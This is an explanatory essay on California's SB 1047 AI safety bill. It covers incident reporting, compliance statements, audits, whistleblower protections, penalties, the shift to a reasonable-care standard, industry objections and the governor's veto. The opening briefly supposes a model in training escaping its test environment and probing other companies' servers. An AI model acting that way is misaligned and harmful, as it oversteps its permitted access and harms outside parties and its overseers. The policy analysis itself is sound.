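The first item is broad because much of reinforcement learning has no ordinary user, only software that sets tasks and scores the results, so almost anything the model does could count as behavior that no user requested. Developers would have had to rely on the requirement of a demonstrable increase in risk to separate reportable incidents from the many other odd things models do in training. A model that wrote a poem instead of solving a task would not have met that requirement. If a model broke out of its test environment and probed other companies' servers, the developer would have found it much harder to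 argue that the risk had not increased. But the bill did not specify how large the increase had to be or how to demonstrate it, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could have exploited that.

### Statements of compliance and audits

The developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first making the model available, or of first using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the safety and security protocol would fail to prevent them. It also had to describe how the signing officer checked the company's compliance, including which materials they reviewed.

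Suppose the company that began training on September 1, 2026 finishes on October 6. It tests the model for four weeks, and on November 3 its engineers start using the model to write code. The assessment and safeguards must be ready by that day, and the statement is due by December 3. If the company discovers on the morning of November 10 that someone has stolen the weights, it must report the theft by the morning of November 13. These dates would be the same even if the company never sold access to the model.

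The statement would have been the state's first direct notice that a company was using a particular model internally. A developer that had filed a statement for the original model would not have needed to file another for a modified version. A company could therefore have filed for a heavily safeguarded model and later given its researchers a version with the refusals removed, without filing again. The prohibition on unreasonable risk would still have applied to that version.

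From January 1, 2026, SB 1047 would also have required every developer of a covered model, released or not, to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and reported on the developer's compliance, any violations, and whether the senior staff responsible for safety had real authority. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the report, and the Attorney General could have requested the full one.

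The June proposal would have required developers to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using a model, starting in 2028. The July version replaced this with annual audits, also starting in 2028. The August text moved the start of the audits to 2026 but did not restore the certificate. An auditor could therefore have found a problem earlier than under the June proposal, but could not have delayed a model's first use by withholding a certificate.

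The earlier date also meant that the first year's auditors might have had only general "best practices" to follow, because California's Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding audit standards.

### What still depended on release

The August amendments did not update every part of the bill to match the new trigger. The retention period for protocols, test records and audit reports still depended on the model being "made available" to customers or the public, so on the most natural reading it did not cover a model that stayed inside the company. A developer could have tested an internal model, filed its statement and later deleted the test results without breaking this rule.

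Similarly, the annual statement of compliance would have been due only if the model or a derivative under the developer's control remained "in commercial or public use" or available for such use. A company that used its model only internally would have had to file the first statement within 30 days, but might not have had to file another in later years, even if its engineers came to rely on the model far more.

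This is an interpretation of the text, and one could reasonably argue against it for the annual statement. A business that uses a model to write the software it sells has arguably put the model "in commercial use". The bill mentioned use and availability separately, so "in commercial use" may have meant more than selling access. But section 22603(b) had a separate phrase for internal use, which the drafters could have repeated here. The argument against this interpretation is weaker for the retention periods, which referred only to models "made available".

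On either reading, the developer would have kept most of its records for an internal model. It still had to reevaluate its safeguards and undergo an audit every year, and the auditor needed the test records to confirm that the company had kept them in replicable form. Records were more likely to be lost later, which would matter if a harm came to light years after the company had retired the model and investigators wanted the test results.

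### What employees could report

The committee's analysis began with a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. Whistleblower protection matters especially for a model kept inside the company, because outsiders cannot examine it.

Under section 22607, a developer could not stop employees from taking certain concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was violating section 22603 or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was too small to be a covered model and the company had broken no law. An engineer who reasonably believed that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations posed such a risk could have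 reported it, although the company had no duty to assess that model.

"Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing the risk of critical harm. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints at least quarterly with officers and directors whom the complaint did not implicate. They had to keep these records for at least seven years, whether or not the model was publicly available, so they might have kept complaints about an internal model longer than the related test results.

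This section would have protected employees only if they reported to the two state offices or through the internal channel. An employee who went to a newspaper would have had to rely on other laws.

### Penalties and court orders

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer under section 22606. Civil penalties for breaking the safety duties were available only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The cap was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For a model trained with $200 million of computing:

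first violation: 0.10 × $200 million = $20 million at most

later violation: 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million at most

The June proposal based the penalty on a broader measure, the whole cost of developing the model except labor. If the same developer had also spent $40 million on data, its first penalty could have reached $24 million.

The cap is less clear for a covered model made by fine-tuning. If a company had spent $12 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $200 million to train, the cap for a first violation would have been either $1.2 million or $21.2 million, depending on whether the original training counted. The smaller cap would have been a weak deterrent for a company that could spend $12 million on fine-tuning alone.

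The harm did not have to be a critical harm. If thieves took a model's weights because the developer had neglected security, the theft could have justified a penalty even if nobody used the stolen copy. But if a company skipped the assessment and used its model internally, and no harm resulted, it would have paid no civil penalty unless the Attorney General could show an imminent risk.

The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, which did not require harm under the enrolled text. A judge could have ordered the company to stop using the model until it completed the assessment. This power was the more useful one for internal models because it could prevent harm, but the Attorney General would first have had to learn of the violation, mainly through statements of compliance, audits or whistleblowers.

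The percentage caps also did not limit a developer's total liability. The Attorney General could seek monetary and punitive damages, which the bill did not cap, and other laws continued to apply. After a disaster that cost $500 million, a $20 million penalty would have been a small part of what the developer could owe. The bill had no criminal penalties, because the August amendments dropped an earlier requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

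Cluster operators and auditors faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations, even if no harm resulted. An operator that forgot to check a customer's identity could therefore have faced a fine in circumstances where a developer that skipped its whole safety assessment could not.

In a case against a developer, the court would often have had to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. The bill listed four considerations, none of them conclusive:

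- the quality of the safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks

The third consideration could have raised or lowered standards. A company with worse security than its rivals would have struggled to defend itself, but if every leading developer had skipped the same precaution, each could have cited the others in its defense. The fourth would have given developers a reason to keep their test records even where no retention period applied, since a company that had deleted them would have had trouble proving how carefully it had tested.

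Developers could not have used contracts or corporate structure to escape these liabilities. The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability to customers in return for access to the model. Courts would also have had to hold affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if the companies had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would have frustrated recovery. An example would be training the model in a subsidiary with no assets.

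## How SB 1047 moved from assurance of safety to reasonable care

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, but reasonable care became its general standard only in August. In earlier drafts, a developer's duties depended on how confident it could be about the abilities of a model it had not yet trained.

Suppose a company in 2024 is about to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Wiener, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the largest existing models at about 10^25, so the new one will use about twenty times as much compute. He also explained that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, while its performance on any single task is harder to predict. The company can expect a better model, but it cannot tell whether that model could help someone make a biological weapon.

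### Ruling out danger in advance

The March 20 version relied on a "positive safety determination". Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable harms, much like the final bill's critical harms, that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning by experts.

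Excluding a possibility takes more than thinking it unlikely. A builder can't exclude a gas pipe under a garden just by doubting that it is there, but checking a reliable survey would probably be enough. The word "reasonably" presumably spared developers from having to rule out far-fetched dangers, but they still needed similarly reliable evidence to rule out more plausible ones.

A developer that could make the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that could not make the determination had to put security measures, a way to shut the model down and a safety protocol in place before training.

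The company in the example could not honestly have made the determination, because it had no model to test and no earlier model of that size to learn from. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a catch-22. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that a developer only had to determine whether it could make the determination, and could go ahead with the safeguards if the answer was no. The committee was right about the text, but it also expected most developers to answer no, so the exemption would rarely have helped anyone before training. It would have been more useful afterward, when developers had to test the finished model and could try again to make the determination.

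The March version contained one real barrier to training. A developer without a positive determination had to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use a hazardous capability to cause a critical harm. The company in the example would have had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for a model of unknown abilities. It would not have needed permission to start, but it would have broken the law by starting if it wrongly judged them sufficient.

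The bill was more lenient toward a developer that wrongly certified its model as safe in good faith. The developer counted as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. This protection did not cover a developer that had relied on an unreasonable determination. The threat of perjury was meant for people who lied, and the bill's supporters later described the offense in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* as intentionally lying on a business statement.

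### Reasonable assurance

By mid-May Wiener had renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption", and on June 5 he relaxed the standard. The California Legislature's amended text required a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

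Suppose the company's experts put the chance of a hazardous capability at 3%. Under the March wording, they would not have excluded the possibility. Under the June wording, they could have argued that 97% confidence was enough assurance. But the bill gave no figure, and a court might well have thought that a 3% chance of enabling mass casualties was too high.

The change would not have helped the company in the example, which had no basis for any such estimate. To qualify for the exemption before training, a planned model had to score lower on all relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had the exemption. A model twenty times the size of its predecessors would almost certainly have failed that comparison. The drafting was also careless, because developers had to find the relevant benchmarks in the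 definition of a covered model, and the June 5 amendments had just removed them.

A developer could lose the exemption by ignoring a reasonably foreseeable risk. The bill treated a risk as foreseeable if a developer of a comparably powerful model, or a recognized standards or testing body, had identified it by the time of release. This rule made sense for companies following others, but the first company to build at a new scale could have argued that a danger nobody had yet found was not foreseeable, even though that company was the most likely to encounter one.

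### The June amendments

On June 18, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. The committee saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as risky. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to CalMatters's transcript, and the committee passed the bill 8 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.

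The bill kept the phrase "reasonable assurance" but now applied it to the protocol every developer needed, which had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. While the earlier exemption had depended on whether the model had a dangerous ability, the new standard depended on how much risk remained after the developer took precautions. A model able to design a pathogen could therefore have met the standard if its developer controlled it tightly enough.

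The committee also deleted the ban on starting a training run that carried an unreasonable risk. It explained that it was strengthening the ban on releasing dangerous models because the existing text required developers to "refrain" from release, which might have meant only that they had to try. It gave no reason for dropping the ban on training, which had used the same word. After June, SB 1047 still required developers to prepare for training, but it no longer expressly prohibited any training run as too dangerous.

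Under the June version, the company in the example no longer had to decide whether the run was too risky to start. But before training, it had to write down specific tests and results that would be enough to provide reasonable assurance, and send the protocol to the Frontier Model Division. If the model later proved dangerous, the state could have argued that the protocol had never provided reasonable assurance, because it failed to prevent the danger. The company would have replied that reasonable assurance did not require certainty, which the definition supported, but it would still have been defending a forecast it made before it understood the model.

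### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Anthropic (2024) asked for a different approach in a letter of July 23 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as written but promised to if legislators adopted all the amendments it proposed. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since the bill would have regulated it, and it already had a voluntary safety policy similar to the protocols the bill required.

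The main objection in Anthropic's letter was to "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought that this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that AI safety was still a matter of original research. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic implied that a state agency was unlikely to get such a policy right in advance when the company that wrote the first one had not.

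The agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and advised the Attorney General on violations. Anthropic objected that the division's mandate was broad and vague, that it would lack firsthand experience of building frontier models, and that its decisions might depend on its political agenda.

The company proposed three rules instead:

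- Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not decide what was in it.
- Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly enforce honesty, by making sure that developers published their protocols and did not misrepresent how well they followed them.
- After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else had helped bring it about.

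Anthropic justified the last rule by contrasting AI developers with laptop manufacturers. Courts do not blame the manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. A developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that developers should have to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

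Deterrence lets developers choose their own precautions, and they are better placed than officials to find ones that work. But it relies on a company being able to pay for the damage it causes. A developer worth $20 billion has the same $20 billion at stake whether it risks a $50 billion disaster or a $500 billion one. Anthropic expected its plan to appeal to honest skeptics of catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril", though that choice would also have put everyone else at risk.

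The company's arguments were also in tension. It opposed setting standards in advance because best practices did not yet exist, but it wanted courts to judge a developer after a catastrophe partly by whether its protocol met best practices. The developer in the example was training something without precedent, so a court might have found few practices to compare it with.

### What Wiener accepted in August

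The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill in mid-August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's AI regulation* quotes his statement that they did not reflect "100% of the changes requested" but included "a number of very reasonable amendments". The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill as passed.

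| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, though an existing agency took over some of its work |
| Before harm occurs, enforce only against missing, unimplemented or dishonest protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly accepted: penalties required harm or an imminent risk, but injunctions could cover any violation |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Accepted, along with other factors |
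| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Remove rules requiring uniform public prices | Accepted |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Rejected: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Mostly rejected, though contractors' duties became lighter |
| Remove the general category of "other grave harms" | Rejected |

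"Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout the bill. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and developers could not foresee every harm. Reasonable care was also the more familiar standard, since courts already use it in ordinary injury cases.

With the Frontier Model Division gone, the Government Operations Agency took over three of its jobs: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested in April that Wiener might strengthen the division instead. The Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the division, stayed to oversee the agency's work under the bill. It grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. One seat was for a member of the AI industry, but no member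 could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would probably have ruled out anyone employed by a leading developer.

The amendments replaced certification under penalty of perjury with statements of compliance, which fell under existing law on filing false documents with a public agency. They also required developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, whereas earlier drafts had required them only to send the full versions to the division. The amendments therefore added some public disclosure, although critics described them as a retreat.

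Under the June 5 text, a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk, while civil penalties had no such condition. The final bill removed the condition for injunctions and added it for civil penalties. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so injunctions would still have been hard to get.

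On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the new version of the bill was "halfway" between the original and the company's proposal (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. The main benefits he saw were that every large developer would have to adopt a protocol and be honest about it, that liability would depend partly on the protocol's quality, and that companies would have a reason to invest in safety research.

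Amodei still worried about injunctions and audits. The agency's safety guidance was voluntary, but its rules for auditors were binding, and auditors had to report on whether a developer had met all its duties, including reasonable care. In theory, the state could have used the audit rules to bring back the detailed standards that Anthropic had opposed. He thought this unlikely, and the bill limited the danger by not requiring developers to adopt an auditor's recommendations.

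### What reasonable care asked of a developer

Reasonable care concerns how someone behaves, given what they know or should know. Suppose a sober, alert driver who is going slowly hits a child who has run out from behind a parked van. A court may well find that the driver took reasonable care. But if the driver had promised that no child would be hurt, they would have broken that promise however carefully they drove. "Reasonable assurance" fell somewhere between reasonable care and such a promise, because it tolerated some doubt but still concerned the outcome.

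Under the August text, the company in the example had to show that it had taken the precautions a careful developer would take when nobody could predict what the model would be able to do. It did not have to make that prediction itself, but the uncertainty was a reason to take more precautions. A careful developer entering an unfamiliar range of compute would probably test the partly trained model often, tighten security as the model's abilities grew, and decide in advance which results would make it stop training.

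The company would have had to show that it had taken reasonable care, first to the public and the Attorney General through its redacted protocol, and later to an auditor. If the Attorney General sued, a judge or jury would have made the final decision. A company that prepared carefully would not have broken its duty of care by training a model that turned out to be dangerous.

SB 1047's rule on using or releasing a model was stricter than its duty of reasonable care. It prohibited both if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it did not mention reasonable care. A company that tested its model diligently but missed a serious danger could have met its duty of care and still violated the prohibition. A court might have softened this by considering only what a reasonable developer could have known about the risk. But as worded, the bill never moved entirely to a standard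 of reasonable care.

### Whether the change weakened the bill

California already imposed a general duty of care through Section 1714 of its Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. The bill's supporters acknowledged this. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that developers were already liable for failing to take reasonable care, and that the bill provided "more clarity than existing tort law". This overlap raises the question of why the state needed a new statute.

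SB 1047 would have changed when the duty applied and who could enforce it. In an ordinary negligence case, a plaintiff must have suffered harm to recover damages. A company that guards its weights carelessly owes no damages under section 1714 as long as nobody steals and misuses them. Under SB 1047, the same company would have been in violation on the first day of training, and the Attorney General could have sued before anyone was harmed.

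The bill would also have made carelessness easier to prove. Someone injured in an attack would normally have to find out what precautions the developer took and persuade a court that they were too weak. The published protocols and audit reports would have provided much of that evidence. Anthropic also thought the bill clarified that a developer may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse by others, which matters because a developer sued after a terrorist attack would first argue that the terrorist was responsible.

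Other critics thought Wiener had given up too much. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* complained that the bill was weaker after following Anthropic's suggestions, and ITPro reported that some industry experts were also upset. They had a point about penalties, because a developer that published a thin protocol could have trained a very large model without risking a fine until harm or an imminent danger resulted. Without the division, the Attorney General would also have had fewer technical staff to help spot such a protocol.

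The August amendments left some preventive duties in the bill. Developers still had to prepare before training, and that month the prohibition on dangerous use came to cover internal use. The bill's controls on training itself had lost more in June, when the Assembly's privacy committee removed the ban on starting an unreasonably risky run. That was a month before Anthropic wrote its first letter.

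Supporters could also point to the factors that courts would have had to consider, especially the quality of a developer's protocol and how it compared with others. These factors came only partly from Anthropic. The June 5 text would have required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that took similar factors into account, including whether a protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to others. In August Wiener moved the idea into the statute itself, where it would have guided judges as well as juries.

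The comparison would have worked well for the second or third company to train at a given scale, because a court could have compared its protocol with its rivals' and seen what was missing. It would have helped much less with the company in the example, because the bill called for a comparison with "developers of comparably powerful models" and there were none. A court would have had to rely on the other factors, such as how rigorously the company had investigated the risks, and on expert witnesses who had never seen such a model.

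## The objections to SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Several of the best-known criticisms of SB 1047 address an earlier version of the bill than the one the legislature voted on. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Representative Zoe Lofgren set out their objections in the first week of August 2024, before that month's amendments. Lofgren wrote again on August 19 with Anna Eshoo, a fellow California Democrat, and OpenAI wrote on August 21. These later letters are a better guide to what opponents still disliked.

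### The campaign and the votes

On August 15, eight of California's Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported. Politico had suggested a personal motive, because Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections.

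Business groups also pressed for a veto. Eight organizations, including NetChoice and TechFreedom, signed the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that SB 1047 was not one of them.

On the other side, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The four professors pointed out that the bill would not require companies to get a license or permission to train a model, or make them strictly liable for a catastrophe.

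Some people in the industry disagreed with their employers. More than 120 employees of frontier AI companies supported the bill, according to its sponsors. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) describes a letter in which two former OpenAI researchers criticized the company's position. Elon Musk called the bill "a tough call" but backed it, although it could have applied to his own company, xAI. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures urged Newsom to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024).

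The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024, by 32 to 1 according to BTW Media. On August 29, it approved the Assembly's amendments by a narrower margin, 30 to 9.

FastDemocracy's bill history records the Assembly vote of August 28 as 48 to 16, while other accounts give 49 to 15. Both add up to 64, so the difference may be one member who changed sides after the roll call. Members were allowed to do this, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) shows one doing so on another bill that day. This explanation is only a guess, but the bill history's figure is the safer one to use. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate's final vote reached that level, but the Assembly's did not on either count.

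### Objections to liability

Many of the objections were about liability, and opponents could also have raised them against a law that regulated models only at release. Li (2024) objected in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* that the original developer would be liable when someone else misused its model. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that contracts usually protect software companies from negligence claims over purely financial losses, and that the bill would expose them to much more liability.

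Senator Wiener had already answered the firm's earlier statements in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), noting that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer. He also claimed that under SB 1047 the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. That claim appears to conflict with Anthropic's complaint three weeks later about penalties before any harm, and the final text allowed injunctions without harm. But Wiener was more convincing than the firm about existing law. Someone injured in an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the model's developer, so the firm's point about contracts had little relevance to the harms the bill addressed.

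Andreessen Horowitz came closest to attacking training-stage duties themselves. It complained that the bill targeted developers "even if they never commercialize or sell their AI model publicly", and that developers would need a shutdown mechanism in place before training.

### Foreseeing harm before training

Li wrote that no developer could predict every possible use of its model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, replied that the bill did not require this. He pointed out that it covered only specific, very serious harms and required reasonable safeguards against them, not a guarantee.

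Lofgren's objection was more technical. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was still at an early stage, that developers had no standardized tests to show reliably whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the federal guidance they were supposed to follow did not yet exist. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still thought there was too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law.

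Other critics attacked the "limited duty exemption" in earlier drafts of the bill. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* claimed that the exemption would require developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. This was an exaggeration, since the exemption was optional. The objection no longer applied once legislators removed the exemption.

The final bill mostly avoided the need to predict a model's dangers before training, because it required only precautions at that stage and left the assessment of dangers until afterward. A developer can protect a model's weights before knowing what the model can do. Uncertainty about a model is a reason to have these precautions, since a developer that could predict every danger would have less need for a way to stop training.

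Andreessen Horowitz also argued that nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered, so every developer would have to build a shutdown capability. This was wrong for most developers, because a company that plans to spend $5 million on computing knows it will not spend $100 million. Only companies planning runs near the threshold would have been unsure.

Lofgren's objection was stronger against the protocol and the later assessment. The bill required developers to write the protocol before anyone had agreed on what careful developers do. The August amendments gave developers more flexibility over testing, but they still could not know in advance whether a court would find their precautions good enough.

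### Open-weight models

Li predicted that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could shut down. Lofgren similarly thought that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could shut down at any time. She cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them yet.

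Wiener replied that the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that the draft at the time included this limit only for modified versions, so a developer would still have to be able to shut down an original model it had given away. The final definition settled the dispute by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled, whether original or modified. The firm also worried that hackers could exploit a kill switch like a backdoor, but this assumed that the switch had to be part of the model, which the bill did not require.

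The final bill could still have discouraged companies from publishing weights, because a developer's precautions had to account for what others might do to its model. A company that sells access to its model can monitor customers and block the dangerous ones. One that publishes the weights can't, so it would have had a harder time showing that its precautions were reasonable. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that this would push developers toward closed models and entrench the largest companies.

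Wiener's supporters could fairly answer that a law against catastrophic harm should discourage the release of a model that can help cause mass casualties. The bill would have covered few open models, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that its $10 million threshold for fine-tuning reflected concerns from the open-source community. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, although she worried that larger public investment could change that. Her objection was also to the rules on release, and is not a reason to let a developer train a large model with weak security.

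### Regulating uses instead of models

Andreessen Horowitz said that American law usually regulates technology when companies offer it to consumers and leaves research and development alone. The firm credited this freedom with much of the country's success. It also noted that federal law already punished people who made biological weapons or carried out large cyberattacks, and argued that the state should penalize bad conduct instead of targeting AI.

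The firm's account is accurate for most software but not for every technology. Bengio and colleagues compared AI with aircraft and medicines, and regulators oversee drug companies' work on a new medicine long before the companies can sell it. Existing criminal law also leaves a gap, because a developer that stores its weights on a badly protected server has not made a weapon or attacked anyone. Someone who steals those weights might be in another country, beyond the reach of American police.

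Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. These controls would help against biological weapons, since an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment even with a model's help. They would do little against cyberattacks, which need only computers.

Both women also wanted lawmakers to focus on harms already happening, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography, and Li said the same about bias and deepfakes. These harms deserve their own laws, but a legislature can pass those as well as a bill on catastrophic risk. California enacted more than a dozen other AI bills that September.

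The blogger thezvi argued that restrictions on uses could not prevent catastrophes, because people can quickly repurpose a general model and nobody can supervise the use of published weights. He also expected such restrictions to burden far more businesses than SB 1047 would. To illustrate the possible burden, he quoted the policy writer Dean Ball on an existing California rule that requires companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

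Rules on how AI is used work best when the harm depends on the decision a system makes, such as when an employer uses AI to screen job applicants. The employer knows what the system is for and can check its results. But these rules do not help with a model that has no users yet.

### State and federal responsibility

OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. It thought both levels of government would do the job less well if states competed for the few available specialists. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Lofgren and Eshoo added that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024)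 called the requirements premature and a duplication of federal efforts.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right. OpenAI objected to the state enforcing safety protocols but did not explain what was wrong with requiring them, and it endorsed the goal of developing frontier models safely.

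OpenAI also relied on federal measures that did much less than SB 1047. It described Biden's executive order as including "a series of voluntary commitments", although the order's reporting duty was mandatory and the companies had made their voluntary commitments separately, months earlier. It also supported three bills in Congress, saying that one would back the new AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources and the third would strengthen education. None of these bills would have required a company to secure its weights before a training run.

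Bengio and colleagues agreed that federal rules would be better "in a perfect world", but noted that Congress was gridlocked. Their reply was convincing in 2024 and became more so in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that OpenAI had cited five months earlier. The federal government has advantages, including access to classified intelligence about who is trying to steal model weights, and these are a reason for Congress to pass a law and override the states' rules if necessary. Until Congress does, the risk will go unregulated if states hold back.

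### Start-ups and companies leaving California

Lofgren saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California, and noted that Meta had withheld a model from Europe because of European rules. OpenAI predicted that engineers would leave the state. Wiener dismissed this as a "tired argument" that people made whenever California regulated anything, and said the bill applied to every developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. Bengio and colleagues thought it absurd that large companies would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety testing.

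Meta's decision shows that a company may withhold a product from a market, which is different from moving its staff. A developer that wanted to sell to Californians would have gained little by moving its headquarters. OpenAI offered no evidence that engineers would choose where to live based on their employer's safety duties.

However, Andreessen Horowitz pointed to a weakness in Wiener's answer, arguing that the bill's text did not require any connection with California and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. A developer might therefore have escaped the bill by leaving the state. The firm also argued that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce, citing *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case. The pork producers lost that case, and California kept its ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, including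 pigs raised in other states.

The pork precedent helps California most when a company sells something there. If a company had trained a model in Texas, used it only in its Texas offices and never offered it to Californians, California would have had a weak claim to regulate the training, whatever Wiener intended. The threat of relocation was therefore most credible for models that companies used only internally, although a company would have had to move the engineers who used the model as well as its machines.

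Andreessen Horowitz was less convincing about start-ups. It claimed that even early-stage companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, whereas the bill counted only the computing used to train a particular model. The firm also compared the threshold to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted supercomputers slower than today's phones. That is a good argument against a threshold based on a fixed number of operations, but SB 1047's cost threshold would have prevented better chips alone from bringing small companies under the law.

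### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also did not accept OpenAI's argument that the subject belonged to the federal government, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He did not mention open weights or the shutdown duty. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies but did not predict that any would leave.

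Newsom first argued that size was the wrong test. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computing used to build a model or on the system's "actual risks". SB 1047 used both. It applied a test of size and cost before training, and a test of the model's actual risks to its use or release. Newsom did not discuss the risk test in his message.

Newsom next argued that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This was a fair criticism, since covering a cheap but dangerous model would have required another law. But such a gap is normally a reason to add a rule for small models rather than reject the one for large models. Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation, and extending the duties to small models would have affected many more companies.

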